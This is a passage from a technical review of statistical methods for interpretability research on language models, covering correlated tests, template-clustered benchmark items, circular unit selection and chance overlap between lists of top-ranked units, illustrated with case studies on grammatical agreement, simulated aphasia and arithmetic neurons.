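Fisher's and Stouffer's methods both produce too many false positives when the tests are positively correlated. If five tasks share a control and none has an effect, a one-sided Stouffer's test of the global null at the 5% level rejects it about 17% of the time. Stouffer's method is easy to correct when the correlation is known. The sum of five independent z-scores has a variance of 5, but with correlations of 0.5 the variance is 5 + 20 × 0.5 = 15, so the researcher divides the sum by √15 instead of √5. Bonferroni's method is valid under any dependence, and so is a version of Simes' method, due to Hommel, that Bogomolov also lists. Hommel's version multiplies Simes' p-value by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m for m p-values, or about 2.28 for five.

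Another option is to enlarge the control set. Making it four times as large as each target set lowers the correlation to 0.2 and the two-task error to about 7%. Writing separate controls for each task removes the correlation, but the extra work may not be worthwhile for a researcher who only wants to test the conjunction null.

Sharing a condition can also make the older test too strict. If researchers test whether a unit responds more to hard sums than to medium ones, and more to medium sums than to easy ones, a stronger response to medium sums lowers the first difference and raises the second. The two differences have a correlation of −0.5, and the two-task test gives a false positive only about 1.2% of the time.

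### Items built from the same template

Benchmark builders often write a template such as "[Name] puts the [object] in the [container] and goes out" and generate many items from it. A unit that is active on stories about kitchens will be active on every item from a kitchen template. If the false-belief templates happen to include more kitchens than the control templates do, the unit will seem to respond to false beliefs, and generating more items will only repeat the accident. (New templates would correct it, unlike a confound that every false-belief story shares.)

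The intraclass correlation, ρ, measures how alike the items from one template are. It is the proportion of the variance in a unit's activity, within one condition, that lies between templates. With m items per template, the variance of the average is larger than for independent items by a factor called the design effect, which *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, takes from the survey statistician Kish:

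design effect = 1 + ρ(m − 1)

Suppose each condition has 10 templates of 10 items, and ρ is 0.5. The design effect is 1 + 0.5 × 9 = 5.5, so the 100 items carry as much information as 100/5.5 ≈ 18 independent ones. An ordinary t-test uses a standard error that is too small by a factor of √5.5 ≈ 2.35. The usual two-sided threshold of 1.96 then works like a threshold of 1.96/2.35 ≈ 0.84, which a unit with no effect exceeds about 40% of the time. More items per template make the error rate worse:

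| Items per template | Items per condition | Equivalent independent items | False passes, one-sided 5% test | False passes, two-sided 5% test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 5% | 5% |
| 10 | 100 | 18 | 24% | 40% |
| 100 | 1,000 | 20 | 41% | 78% |

The equivalent number can never exceed the number of templates divided by ρ, which is 20 here.

This kind of dependence also breaks the conjunction-null test, whose proof requires that a unit with no effect in task j pass test j at most 5% of the time. If the real figure is 24%, a unit with strong effects in every other task will pass the conjunction 24% of the time. Correcting for many units doesn't fix this. A one-sided threshold of 0.05/131,072 means a t of about 4.95, which inflated t-values exceed about 1.7% of the time. If ρ were 0.5 for every unit and no unit had an effect, about 2,300 units would pass in one task.

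Neuroscientists use the term pseudoreplication for the mistake of treating repeated measurements of one thing as measurements of several. In *The problem of pseudoreplication in neuroscientific studies*, Lazic (2010) examined one issue of *Nature Neuroscience* and found the mistake in 12% of the papers. Another 36% were suspected of it but gave too little information to be sure. A researcher would make the same mistake with a language model by counting each token of a sentence as a separate observation.

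### How strongly benchmark items cluster

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, measured the effect on the accuracy of Anthropic's models. DROP and RACE-H ask several questions about each passage of text, and MGSM asks each mathematics problem in ten languages. The last column divides the number of questions by the square of the ratio:

| Benchmark | Questions | Groups | Clustered standard error ÷ ordinary one | Equivalent independent questions |
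|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 3.05 | 1,030 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 1.88 | 710 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 1.10 | 2,890 |

Templates have a similar effect. In *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic*, Enevoldsen, Herchert and colleagues (2026) built 100 templates of school mathematics problems in each of 15 languages and generated 20 questions from each template. The 2,000 questions in each language measured a model's accuracy about as precisely as 213 of the original, separately written questions would. Going from 10 to 20 questions per template reduced the standard error by only 3%, and an unlimited number would reduce it by at most another 3.4%. Halving the standard error would take about 400 templates. Their generator changes names, numbers and surface details, and they expect that extra questions would be more useful if it also varied the problem's structure.

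Allowing for clusters can change a conclusion. *The Frontier Must Grow* (2026) reports on a model trained on problems it proposed itself, and measures its progress with an exam of 889 items from 25 templates. The main test treated the items as independent. When errors were clustered by template, the gains in the first two rounds of training held up in all four lineages of the model. The third round's gain averaged 5.7 percentage points, but its 95% interval excluded zero in only one lineage.

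These figures are for accuracy. The intraclass correlation of a unit's activity could be higher or lower and will vary from unit to unit, but a researcher can calculate it from the recordings used for the t-statistics. Stories written by a language model may also cluster. If the 100 false-belief stories that GPT-5 wrote for *On Emergent Social World Models* reused 20 plots, they would provide less evidence than 100 unrelated stories, even though nobody would have labelled the plots as templates.

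### Remedies for clustered items

Clustered standard errors, which Miller recommends for benchmarks, allow for the dependence directly. For the mean of one condition with n items,

SE² = (1/n²) × Σ over templates of (Σ over the template's items of (activity − mean))²

The deviations of unrelated items within a template tend to cancel in the inner sum, so the standard error is close to the ordinary one. If the items are alike, their deviations add up before they are squared, and the standard error grows. The denominator of the t-statistic is then √(SE² for targets + SE² for controls).

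The formula is reliable only with many templates. *GYROval* gives about 50 clusters (here, templates) as the usual minimum and reports that with 11 to 20, a nominal 5% test has a false positive rate of 8% to 12%. *The Frontier Must Grow* reduces this problem by multiplying the standard error by √(G/(G − 1)), where G is the number of templates, and using a t-distribution with G − 1 degrees of freedom.

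Other methods make different assumptions:

- *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) uses a model with a random intercept for each cluster. It assumes that any two items in a cluster are equally correlated, whereas the clustered formula does not.
- *evalci* (2026), a software library, uses a bootstrap that resamples whole clusters instead of single items.
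- *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues that intervals based on the normal approximation fail on small sets of clustered questions, and offers a Bayesian model in which each cluster has its own accuracy.

For a hundred thousand units and a handful of templates, the most practical method is probably to average each unit's activity over the items of each template and run the t-test on the averages. With 10 templates per condition, the test compares 10 numbers with 10 numbers, and its error rate is correct if the averages roughly follow a bell curve. But it has little power after a correction for 131,072 units, because a unit would need a t of about 7.4, or a difference of 3.3 standard deviations between the template averages. With 100 templates per condition, a difference of 0.72 standard deviations would be enough. The first test had high power because it counted the same chance variation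 many times, so this loss of power is not a reason to prefer it.

A permutation test does not assume a bell curve. The researcher randomly reassigns the labels "target" and "control" to whole templates, recalculates the difference, and repeats this many times. The p-value is the proportion of assignments that give a difference at least as large as the observed one. With 10 templates in each condition, there are 184,756 assignments, so the smallest possible one-sided p-value is about 0.000005. With three in each, there are only 20, so even perfect separation gives p = 0.05. Shuffling single items would break up the templates and produce the same false precision as the ordinary t-test.

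The best remedy comes before the analysis. In a minimal pair, the researcher writes a target and a control from the same template, changing only what the function requires. For example, Anna either leaves before someone moves the keys or stays and watches. The kitchen is in both versions, so its effect cancels when the researcher subtracts one from the other. Suppose the true difference is 0.2 standard deviations, with 100 targets, 100 controls and ρ = 0.5. These are the expected t-values if the standard errors are correct:

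| Design | Expected t |
|---|---|
| 10 target templates and 10 different control templates | 0.6 |
| 200 unrelated stories | 1.4 |
| 100 minimal pairs from 10 templates | 2.0 |

A paired test on single items still assumes that the effect is the same size in every template. If the unit responds to Anna's belief in some templates but not others, the differences cluster by template. A researcher who wants to generalise to new templates should therefore average the differences within each template before testing them. For a permutation test, the researcher swaps the two labels in all of a template's pairs at once, which gives 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible labellings for 10 templates.

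### Selecting and testing on the same texts

Ranking units by their response and then measuring the top units' response on the same texts is circular, because noise helped put those units at the top. Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues call this "double dipping" in *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience* (2009). They read all 134 functional MRI papers that five leading journals published in 2008 and found at least one such analysis in 42%. They don't claim that all these papers reached false conclusions, since the distortion may have been small or affected a minor result.

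Kriegeskorte and colleagues' first demonstration used scans of people who judged whether pictured objects were animate or whether they were pleasant. They selected voxels that differed between any two conditions in the full dataset, and only then divided the data into a training half and a test half. A simple classifier could tell which judgement people were making with over 90% accuracy, but it did equally well on random numbers. When they selected voxels without using the test half, accuracy for the judgement fell to chance, so the selection had created that result. Selection had also inflated accuracy for the category of object, which fell to about 75% but was still significant.

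A conjunction does not prevent the bias that comes from selecting units and measuring their responses on the same texts. Suppose none of the 131,072 units responds in any of three independent tasks, and a researcher selects the 1% with the highest minimum t. These 1,310 units would all have a t above about 0.79 in each task, with an average of about 1.36. With 100 texts in each group, their activity would average 0.19 standard deviations higher on targets than on controls in all three tasks. A chart of these averages would look like a consistent general response, even though the expected difference on new texts is zero.

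Testing every unit with a proper correction avoids circularity because the threshold already accounts for the search. *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience* recommends considering this approach first. Circularity arises when researchers select units and then use the same data to estimate or test something else in them. In the paper's second demonstration, a simulated region responded equally to conditions A and B and not at all to D. The contrast A − D, with a strict threshold, located the region correctly. But testing A − B in the same data found a false difference in 20 of 100 simulations at the 5% level, because voxels at the region's edge had passed the threshold partly because noise had raised their measured response to A.

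Suppose no unit in a network has an effect, and a researcher selects the top 1% of units by A − C. The selected units will have an average t of about 2.7 in that contrast and about 1.3 in B − C, because the two contrasts share a control and have a correlation of 0.5. This bias makes task B look like a successful test on a new task, although its target stories contributed nothing to the result.

Selecting units by a measure that seems unrelated to the test can also bias the result. For example, a researcher might select the units with the highest sum of average activity on targets and average activity on controls, then test whether they respond more to the targets. This is fine if the groups are the same size. But with 200 targets and 400 controls, the target average is noisier, so its noise has more influence on which units are selected. Even if no unit has an effect, the top 1% will have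 an average t of about 0.9 in favour of the targets. Selecting by the average over all 600 texts removes the bias if the two groups have equal variance.

*Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* describes a subtler case, in which researchers find no overall change in a set of neurons after a treatment and then divide the neurons by their activity beforehand. The quiet neurons seem to become more active, but some were quiet only by chance in the first measurement and would have seemed to recover without treatment. A researcher who groups a language model's units by their response to one benchmark and then measures how fine-tuning changes each group could see the same pattern.

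The standard remedy is to select on one part of the data and test on another. Fedorenko and colleagues did this in their study of seven hard tasks, as did the language-model studies that checked their units on held-out examples. In brain imaging, researchers can select on odd-numbered runs and test on even-numbered ones, because a second scan of the same picture has new noise. Rerunning a language model on the same text normally adds no new noise, so the two parts must contain different texts.

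When a researcher selects units on one half of the data and tests them on the other, the halves must contain different templates as well as different items. Suppose each condition has 10 templates, items from the same template have a correlation of ρ = 0.5, and each half gets five items from every template. Both halves then share the same template noise, so their results have a correlation of about 0.83 across units with no effect. If the researcher treated the items as independent, the top 1% of these units from the first half would have an average t of nearly 4 in the second. If the second half used only new templates, their expected t would be zero.

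Cross-validation, which holds out a different part of the data each time, uses the data more efficiently than a single split, but the researcher has to repeat the selection from scratch in every round. The rounds also aren't independent replications. With ten splits of 90% and 10%, any two selection sets share roughly nine tenths of their texts, so a significant result in nine of the ten splits is weaker evidence than nine successes in ten separate experiments. Writing new texts is usually easy enough that cross-validation is unnecessary.

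Holding out a whole task tests whether a unit's response extends beyond the tasks used to select it, whereas new items from the same tasks test only whether the response was due to chance. With five tasks, the researcher can select units on four and test them on the fifth, then repeat the process until each task has been held out once. Each held-out task needs its own controls and templates.

### Units that rise and fall together

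Correlation between units doesn't change each unit's p-value, but it matters when researchers correct for testing many units or count how many passed. Units in a transformer are often correlated, partly because each block adds its result to the output of the previous block, so a coordinate can keep much of its value from one block to the next. The 131,072 units of Llama 3 8B are 4,096 coordinates, each measured at 32 depths.

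Dividing 5% by the number of units is safe under any correlation, but it can be much too strict. If the units formed 1,000 groups whose members always moved together, dividing by 1,000 would be enough, and the required t would fall from about 4.95 to 3.9.

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure controls the false discovery rate if the tests are independent or have a certain kind of positive dependence. The Benjamini–Yekutieli version allows any dependence but divides the threshold by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m, where m is the number of tests. For 131,072 units, this sum is about 12.4. Researchers often use Benjamini–Hochberg for conjunctions. For example, *Meta-analytic evidence for distinct neural correlates*, a study of placebo pain relief, takes the larger of two p-values in each voxel and applies the procedure across voxels.

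The guarantee isn't obvious in such cases, because combined p-values may lack the positive dependence that the original ones had. Bogomolov proves that it still holds for most of the dependence structures in the paper, given a suitable way of combining the p-values. The proofs don't cover every mixture of positive and negative correlations. The guarantee for adaFilter is narrower, because its proof assumes that all the original p-values are independent, according to *A New Approach to Partial Conjunction Analysis in Neuroimaging* (Dey, Vesely and Dickhaus, 2025).

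Results can be acceptable on average and still be very bad in single runs, as they were for BHY with strongly correlated voxels. If none of about 131,000 units has an effect and a researcher accepts every unit with p < 0.001, the expected number of false passes is 131, whatever the correlation. With independent units, the actual number will almost always be between 95 and 170. If the units fall into 131 groups of about 1,000 that pass or fail together, there will be no false passes 88% of the time and 1,000 or more in the other 12%. A long list of passing units is then weak evidence that any of them has an effect. In simulations by Dey and colleagues, correlation between voxels hardly changed average power but made power less predictable from one dataset to the next.

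Permutation can fit the correction to the correlations among a network's units. The researcher shuffles the condition labels among whole templates, using the same shuffle for every unit, and records the largest t in the network. After a few thousand shuffles, the 95th percentile of these maxima becomes the threshold. When many units are correlated, the maxima tend to be smaller, so the threshold is lower than Bonferroni's.

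For a conjunction, the researcher should divide the 5% by the number of tasks before setting these thresholds. Suppose all the units' scores rise and fall together, half of the units lack an effect in task A, and the other half lack one in task B. With a 5% threshold in each task, a false positive in A can let the first half pass and a false positive in B can let the second half pass, so the chance of at least one false pass is nearly 10%. Bonferroni's correction doesn't need this division, because it limits each unit's chance of a false pass, and those chances add up to at most 5%.

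Correlated noise between units inflates t more when the units are the observations in the test. *Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model* reports a t of 26.4 from a test across 309 body-selective units. If the noise in those units had an average correlation of only 0.1, the design effect would be 1 + 0.1 × 308 ≈ 32, and dividing t by the square root of that would reduce it to about 4.7. To generalise to new pictures, researchers should average the units' responses to each picture and test across pictures.

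### Dependence, affected tests and remedies

| Dependence | Tests it breaks | Tests that stay valid | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks share a control condition | The 1999 global-null test; the largest-p test for "at least u of n" when u is below n; Fisher's and Stouffer's methods | The conjunction-null test; Bonferroni's method | Use a test that allows dependence, adjust for the known correlation, or write separate controls |
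| Items share templates, and each template belongs to one condition | Every test that treats the items as independent, including the conjunction-null test | Tests on template averages; permutation of whole templates | Write more templates or minimal pairs; use clustered errors if there are about 50 templates or more |
| The same texts serve for selecting and testing | Later tests and effect sizes for the selected units | A corrected test of every unit | Test on new texts from new templates, or on a held-out task with its own controls |
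| Units are correlated | Benjamini–Hochberg under some kinds of dependence; adaFilter's guarantee; tests that count units as observations | Each unit's own p-value; Bonferroni's correction | Use Benjamini–Yekutieli or permutation maxima; test across texts |

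## Overlap between top-ranked units, and how much chance would give

Most studies of language models rank units separately for each task, keep the top 1% of each ranking, and count the units that two lists share. Some studies report this count as a percentage of one list. Others use the Jaccard index, which is the number of units on both lists divided by the number on at least one. If two lists of 1,000 units share 200, the overlap is 20% and the Jaccard index is 200/1,800 ≈ 0.11.

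### What a place on two lists means

A unit can rank in the top 1% for two tasks without having an effect in both, because the cut-off depends on how the other units scored and doesn't control any error rate.

The cut can also exclude general units. Suppose 20,000 of a network's 100,000 units respond in both of two tasks, but how strongly a unit responds in one task is unrelated to how strongly it responds in the other. With enough stimuli, nearly all 20,000 would pass a conjunction test. Each list includes only 1,000 of them, so the two lists share about 1,000 × 1,000/20,000 = 50 units. A researcher who sees this 5% overlap may conclude that the tasks use different units, although every unit on either list responds in both tasks.

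With more than two tasks, overlap between pairs is a poor guide to how many units are on every list. Suppose lists A and B have 500 of their 1,000 units in common, B and C have a different 500 in common, and A and C have the remaining 500. Every pair overlaps by half, yet no unit is on all three lists. In general, if every pair of n lists overlaps by a proportion s, the part of each list that must be common to all n is only

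1 − (n − 1) × (1 − s)

or nothing, if this is negative. With three lists, s has to exceed 50% before the formula guarantees a single unit common to all of them. With ten lists, it has to exceed 89%. A researcher who wants to claim that some units serve every task should therefore count the units on all the lists, or on at least u of them.

### Chance overlap

If each list were a random draw of K units from a network of N, the expected number on all of m lists would be

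N × (K/N)^m

With 100,000 units and 1,000 on each list, two lists share 10 units on average by chance, a Jaccard index of 10/1,990 ≈ 0.005. Three lists share 0.1 units on average, so even one unit on all three would be fairly unusual.

The overlap expected by chance rises with the size of the lists. *Translation Heads* (2026) compares two sets of attention heads involved in translation, each the top 5% for its function, and describes them as "mostly disjoint" because their Jaccard index is typically below 0.2. Two random sets of that size would have an index of about 0.026. Sets with an index of 0.2 are mostly disjoint, but they share a third of their heads, nearly seven times the 5% expected by chance.

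Dividing the observed overlap by the chance level can also mislead, because the largest possible ratio depends on the size of the network. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) compares the heads that matter most for sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong) with those that matter most for lying. In Gemma 2 2B, the two lists share 13 of 15 heads, which is 12 times chance. In Llama 3.1 70B, they share 57 of 72, which is 56 times chance. The ratio is much higher in the larger model, but the proportion of shared heads is lower (79% versus 87%).

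Overlap also depends on the size of the parts being compared. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) looks for the circuit behind each of several tasks, meaning the set of parts that contribute most to the model's answers. With one method of scoring the parts, the circuits of any two tasks in the Gemma 2 models had a Jaccard index between 0.62 and 1.00 when the parts were large components. The average index for single neurons was never above 0.12. Two tasks can use different neurons in the same component, so shared components don't imply shared neurons.

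### The hypergeometric test

To test whether two lists share more units than random lists would, researchers use the hypergeometric distribution. The probability that two random lists of K units share exactly x is

P(x) = C(K, x) × C(N − K, K − x) / C(N, K)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The p-value is the sum of these probabilities from the observed overlap upwards. For lists of 1,000 from 100,000 units, an overlap of 16 gives p ≈ 0.047. An overlap of 30 gives p ≈ 2 × 10⁻⁷, although 97% of each list is still unshared.

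Tiny p-values are therefore normal. *Rewired or Gated?* (2026) compares the most important heads in language models before and after instruction tuning, the training that teaches a model to follow requests. Every overlap has p ≤ 7 × 10⁻¹⁵. This rules out the overlap being an accident of the cut-off, which was the test's purpose. But instruction tuning starts from the original model's weights, so the two lists would be expected to be related anyway.

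### Why the test is too easy to pass

The null hypothesis of the hypergeometric test is that every unit is equally likely to appear on each list. Real networks violate it in ways that have nothing to do with a shared function. This table gives the expected overlap between two lists of 1,000 from 100,000 units in four cases where the tasks have no function in common:

| Situation | Shared units expected |
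|---|---|
| Both lists are random | 10 |
| Both lists come from the same tenth of the network's layers | 100 |
| Half of each list comes from the same 2,000 units, which affect the model's output on any input | 128 |
| No unit has an effect, but the two contrasts share a control condition | 129 |

The hypergeometric test would overwhelmingly reject its null hypothesis in the last three cases. How much the third case matters depends on the score. Ranking units by the raw difference in activity tends to put those with large or variable activity at the top of every list. Welch's t reduces this problem because it divides by the spread, but it doesn't help with a unit that responds to something present in both contrasts, such as an unexpected word.

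A stricter test shuffles the units' labels within each layer, so that every layer keeps its share of both lists. The expected overlap is then

sum over layers of (units on list A × units on list B) / (units in the layer)

which gives 100 in the second case above. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* reports this test for eight models. In all eight, the overlap between sycophancy and lying stayed significant at p < 0.0001, about the smallest value that 10,000 shuffles can give. Clustering by layer therefore can't explain the result, though heads that matter for every task still could.

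To allow for such heads or units, the researcher can group the units in each layer by their variance or their influence on unrelated text, and shuffle only within the groups. For block outputs, a coordinate's values in successive blocks are correlated, so one coordinate may be on both lists in 20 blocks and count as 20 shared units. The researcher can preserve this correlation by applying the same shuffle of coordinates in every block.

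Unrelated tasks provide a more direct baseline, because units that matter for every task will rank highly on those too. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) studies models with planted triggers, each tied to a language, and compares the heads involved in each trigger with the heads involved in ordinary text in that language. The Jaccard index ranges from 0.18 to 0.43, compared with nearly zero for shuffled heads. But the heads for the French trigger also overlap with those for German text by more than shuffling would predict, so part of the overlap isn't specific to French. The French-specific part is better measured by how far the trigger's overlap with French text exceeds its overlap with German text. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* makes this kind of comparison across 46 tasks by shuffling the labels that assign the tasks to domains.

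A network with random weights is another baseline. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. Without a correction for multiple comparisons, the standard analysis found voxels that predicted the emotions in the photographs. The paper reports a similar result from a language model with random weights, given 300 sentences from film reviews. Some directions in the model's activity correlated with whether the review was positive, and a simple classifier could predict this better than chance. The correlations would probably disappear after a correction, but the paper warns of harder cases, where an effect is much larger than chance would give but no larger than in a random network.

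A researcher could apply this to overlap by building the same lists in randomised copies of the network. Any overlap there must come from the texts or the architecture, for example because both tasks' targets contain more plural nouns than their controls. Twenty copies are enough to reach p < 0.05, since the smallest possible p-value with B copies is 1/(B + 1). But randomised networks lack whatever training creates, including units that become influential on every input, so this baseline complements the unrelated tasks and can't replace them. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also suggests resetting a single block or using partly trained versions of the model.

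### Sixty-seven grammatical phenomena

In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2026) listed the top-ranked units for each of 67 phenomena of English grammar in seven models with 1.5 to 7.2 billion parameters. They used sentences from BLiMP, a benchmark with 1,000 sentence pairs per phenomenon. The sentences in each pair differ slightly, and only one is grammatical. For each phenomenon, they measured every unit's absolute activation at the last token and kept the 1% of units with the highest Welch's t between grammatical and ungrammatical sentences.

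They first checked how well the lists replicate. Lists from two halves of the same phenomenon shared between 63% and 95% of their units, compared with the 1% expected by chance. When they took only grammatical sentences and labelled half of them "ungrammatical" at random, the overlap between halves fell to 1.03%. This shows that units with unusually large or variable activity don't produce the overlap by themselves. The test can't rule out a confound that differs between the real grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, because random labels remove that difference too.

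Lists for different phenomena overlapped much less, except for agreement, where one word has to match another in a feature such as number. These are the average overlaps:

| Kind of agreement | With the same kind | With other kinds of agreement | With other phenomena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Determiner and noun ("these books") | 69% | 22% | 8% |
| Subject and verb ("she walks") | 40% | 23% | 7% |
| Pronoun and antecedent ("she saw herself") | 23% | 15% | 6% |

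The last column shows that the random baseline is too weak, because even phenomena with no obvious connection to agreement share six to eight times as many units with it as expected by chance. Comparing the last two columns is more informative and supports Kryvosheieva and colleagues' claim that agreement is a real category for these models.

The lexical control used by Kryvosheieva and colleagues complicates the claim. They swapped a noun or verb for another of similar length and frequency, which made the sentence odd but kept it grammatical, and listed the units that responded to the change. The agreement lists shared 13% of their units with these lists, less than they shared with one another but more than they shared with the lists for other grammatical phenomena. They conclude that the agreement units mainly capture syntax, but some of the shared units may respond to any unexpected word.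 The noun swaps replaced the first noun, whereas they measured activity at the last token. If the mismatched word tends to come late in the agreement sentences, the control would underestimate the effect of unexpected words.

Clustering by layer can lower overlap as well as raise it, and may explain why some phenomena share fewer units than chance predicts. One kind of subject–verb agreement and one kind of island effect (a restriction on moving question words) shared only 0.05% of their units, a twentieth of the chance level. In a separate analysis of the parts inside each block, units for subject–verb agreement were mostly in the final layers and units for island effects were mostly in the initial ones.

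No unit in any model was on all 67 lists. The most general one, in Gemma 3 4B, was on 52. If the lists were random, that model would be unlikely to have a unit on even eight of them. Kryvosheieva and colleagues take their results as evidence against generic units for syntax, but the lack of a unit on all 67 lists is weak support for this. A general unit with an independent 90% chance of making each list would make all 67 with probability 0.9⁶⁷ ≈ 0.0009. The low overlap between categories is better evidence, because lists dominated by general units would overlap heavily. Even so, many units below the cutoff might respond weakly to every phenomenon.

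The cut-off affects the numbers but not the pattern. The overlap of subject–verb agreement with other categories was 8% when the lists held the top 0.5% of units, 9% for the top 1% and 17% for the top 5%. These overlaps were 17, 9 and 3 times what chance would give.

#### Other languages

In Gemma, the Russian agreement lists shared 10% of their units with the English lists, and the Chinese lists shared 2% with the English lists. Kryvosheieva and colleagues report that different types of agreement overlap in Russian and Chinese too. The Russian results support this, since each type shared 22% to 26% of its units with other types and 16% to 19% with the rest of Russian grammar. In Chinese, the types shared only 0.5% to 2.5% with one another, which is close to chance and about the same as their overlap with other Chinese phenomena.

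They also compared subject–verb agreement across 57 languages. Languages with more similar syntax tended to share more units (rank correlation 0.46). The reported p-value of 7.9 × 10⁻⁸⁴ treats 1,586 pairs of languages as independent, although each language appears in dozens of pairs. Shuffling the languages would give a more realistic p-value. Similar languages also tend to share words and an alphabet, so the correlation may not come from syntax.

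#### Ablations

Setting a phenomenon's units to zero lowered accuracy on new sentence pairs for that phenomenon by 7.6 percentage points on average, compared with 1.7 for random units. The drop was 21 points in Gemma, 13 in Mistral and less than 1 in DeepSeek. When Kryvosheieva and colleagues used an average value instead of zero, accuracy fell by 7.9 points for the selected units and 5.8 for random units, so the effect specific to the selected units was much smaller. They didn't separately remove the units that different types of agreement share, and they say further interventions are needed to show how much those units matter.

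### Attention heads and simulated aphasia

*Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) looked for heads whose removal makes a model write like a person with aphasia, a language disorder caused by brain damage. People with Broca's aphasia speak in short, halting fragments, while people with Wernicke's aphasia speak fluently but convey little. The models generated either the story of Cinderella or instructions for making a peanut butter and jelly sandwich. A classifier, trained largely on transcripts of people doing the same tasks, then evaluated each answer.

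The search first removed each head alone and ranked the heads by how strongly the answer then resembled the target type of aphasia. It then removed heads together in that order until the classifier gave the target a probability above 50%. Finally, it restored every head that it could without losing the effect. The result is a "lesion", a set of heads whose joint removal produces the impairment.

The study compared Broca and Wernicke lesions within the same model and task. Across 13 such pairs, the lesions shared 517 heads, compared with 165 expected by chance, and the hypergeometric test gave p < 0.01 in 11 pairs. But 134 of the shared heads were tied in both rankings because removing any one of them alone left the classifier's probability unchanged. The search kept tied heads in layer order, so both lesions gained the same heads in the same order. Without the ties, the lesions shared 383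 heads, compared with 156 expected by chance, and the overlap remained significant in 9 pairs. Breaking ties at random, separately for each search, would have avoided the problem.

The remaining overlap may still come from heads that disrupt any answer, which the hypergeometric test can't distinguish from heads with a specific role in language. When removing a head made an answer more Broca-like, it usually made the answer more Wernicke-like too, with a median rank correlation of 0.93. Lesions that cause an unrelated change, such as a switch to another topic, would be a better baseline.

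The study also compared lesions for the same impairment on the two tasks. Of nine such pairs, seven shared at least one head and five shared significantly more than chance. These are some of the pairs:

| Model and target | Heads in Cinderella lesion | Heads in sandwich lesion | Shared | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, Wernicke | 244 | 188 | 92 | 38.2 |
| Llama 2 13B, Broca | 101 | 87 | 28 | 5.5 |
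| Qwen 3.5 9B, any aphasia | 73 | 67 | 14 | 5.5 |
| Pythia 1B, Broca | 27 | 35 | 11 | 7.4 |
| Pythia 1B, any aphasia | 8 | 15 | 0 | 0.9 |

Ties were common here too. In Llama 2 13B, 55 of the 76 heads shared across its three pairs were tied on both tasks. Four of the five significant pairs remained significant without the tied heads.

Removing only the shared heads did not produce the target impairment on either task in any of the seven pairs, and the classifier's probability for the target stayed below 10%. Removing every head that was in either lesion produced the impairment on both tasks in only one of the nine pairs, aphasia in Pythia 1B. The two lesions in that pair had no heads in common.

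The shared heads may still matter despite these failures. The search had already restored every head it could without losing the effect, so in most lesions restoring any one more head was enough to lose it. Removing only the shared heads restores many others at once, which was almost certain to fail. Each lesion was also fitted to one answer to one prompt, and the Broca and Wernicke lesions produced their intended type of aphasia in only 1 of 184 answers to other prompts. Two lesions found this way may share heads that matter for language in general without sharing a mechanism for either type of aphasia.

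## Choosing tasks that differ in everything but the function

A conjunction test rules out a rival explanation only if that explanation fails to account for the component's response in at least one task. If all the tasks share a flaw, no choice of statistic can remove it, and adding tasks helps only if the new ones lack that flaw.

### A unit that tracks answer letters

Suppose a researcher tests for theory of mind with five multiple-choice benchmarks, each with its own kind of story. One unit in the model has nothing to do with minds, but its activity is half a standard deviation higher when the correct answer is "A" than when it is any other letter. In every benchmark, "A" happens to be correct for 60% of the target questions and 20% of the control questions. The expected difference in each benchmark is

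0.5 × (0.60 − 0.20) = 0.2 standard deviations

With 1,000 questions of each kind, the expected t is about 4.5, and the unit passes all five tests at the 5% level about 99% of the time. Adding a sixth benchmark with the same imbalance would hardly change that rate.

Adding a single task of a different kind would usually screen out a unit that responds to the letter "A". If the model has to finish a sentence in its own words, there are no option letters, so the expected difference between targets and controls is zero and the unit passes that task only 5% of the time. Shuffling the options so that "A" is correct equally often for targets and controls has the same effect and takes less work. Reversing the imbalance, so that "A" is correct more often for the controls, works even better, because the expected t is then −4.5 and the unit almost never passes.

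Shuffling balances the letters, but a unit's response may still depend on the multiple-choice format, so the researcher needs to vary the format as well.

It helps to list the features that differ between targets and controls in each planned task, as in this example:

| Task | Unbalanced answer letters | More mental verbs in the targets | More people in the targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| False-belief stories with lettered options | Yes | Yes | Yes |
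| Desire stories that the model completes freely | No | Yes | No |
| Comic strips without words | No | No | Yes |

Every column contains a "no", so a unit that responds to just one of these features will tend to fail at least one task. But a unit that responds to both people and mental verbs could pass all three, because each task has at least one of the two. At least one task should therefore remove several features at once.

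### The same sums as symbols, code and words

Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, gave three Llama models the same kinds of arithmetic problem in three formats: symbols, Python code and word problems. They used only problems that the model answered correctly, and ranked neurons in the later layers using 100 prompts per operation and format. They first estimated each neuron's contribution by attribution patching, which uses gradients. For the top 2,000 neurons in each layer, they then measured the contribution directly by replacing the neuron's activity with its activity on a different problem and recording the change in the answer's probability.

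In Llama 3 8B, 784 neurons were on the addition lists for all three formats. If each list held the top 200 neurons from each of 16 layers, three random lists would share fewer than one neuron on average.

To find out what the shared neurons respond to, Naganna and Kalita's team labelled each one separately in each format. One neuron might be most active when the result is in a certain range, another when one of the numbers being added has a certain digit pattern. A neuron can have several labels. The last two columns show how often a neuron's labels fell into exactly the same families in all three formats, before and after the team shuffled the labels.

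| Operation | Shared neurons | Neurons with a label | Labelled in all three formats | Exact match | Exact match by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 784 | 594 | 96.0% | 53.9% | 5.2% |
| Subtraction | 803 | 761 | 96.8% | 23.5% | 0.9% |
| Multiplication | 733 | 733 | 99.9% | 20.1% | 2.4% |
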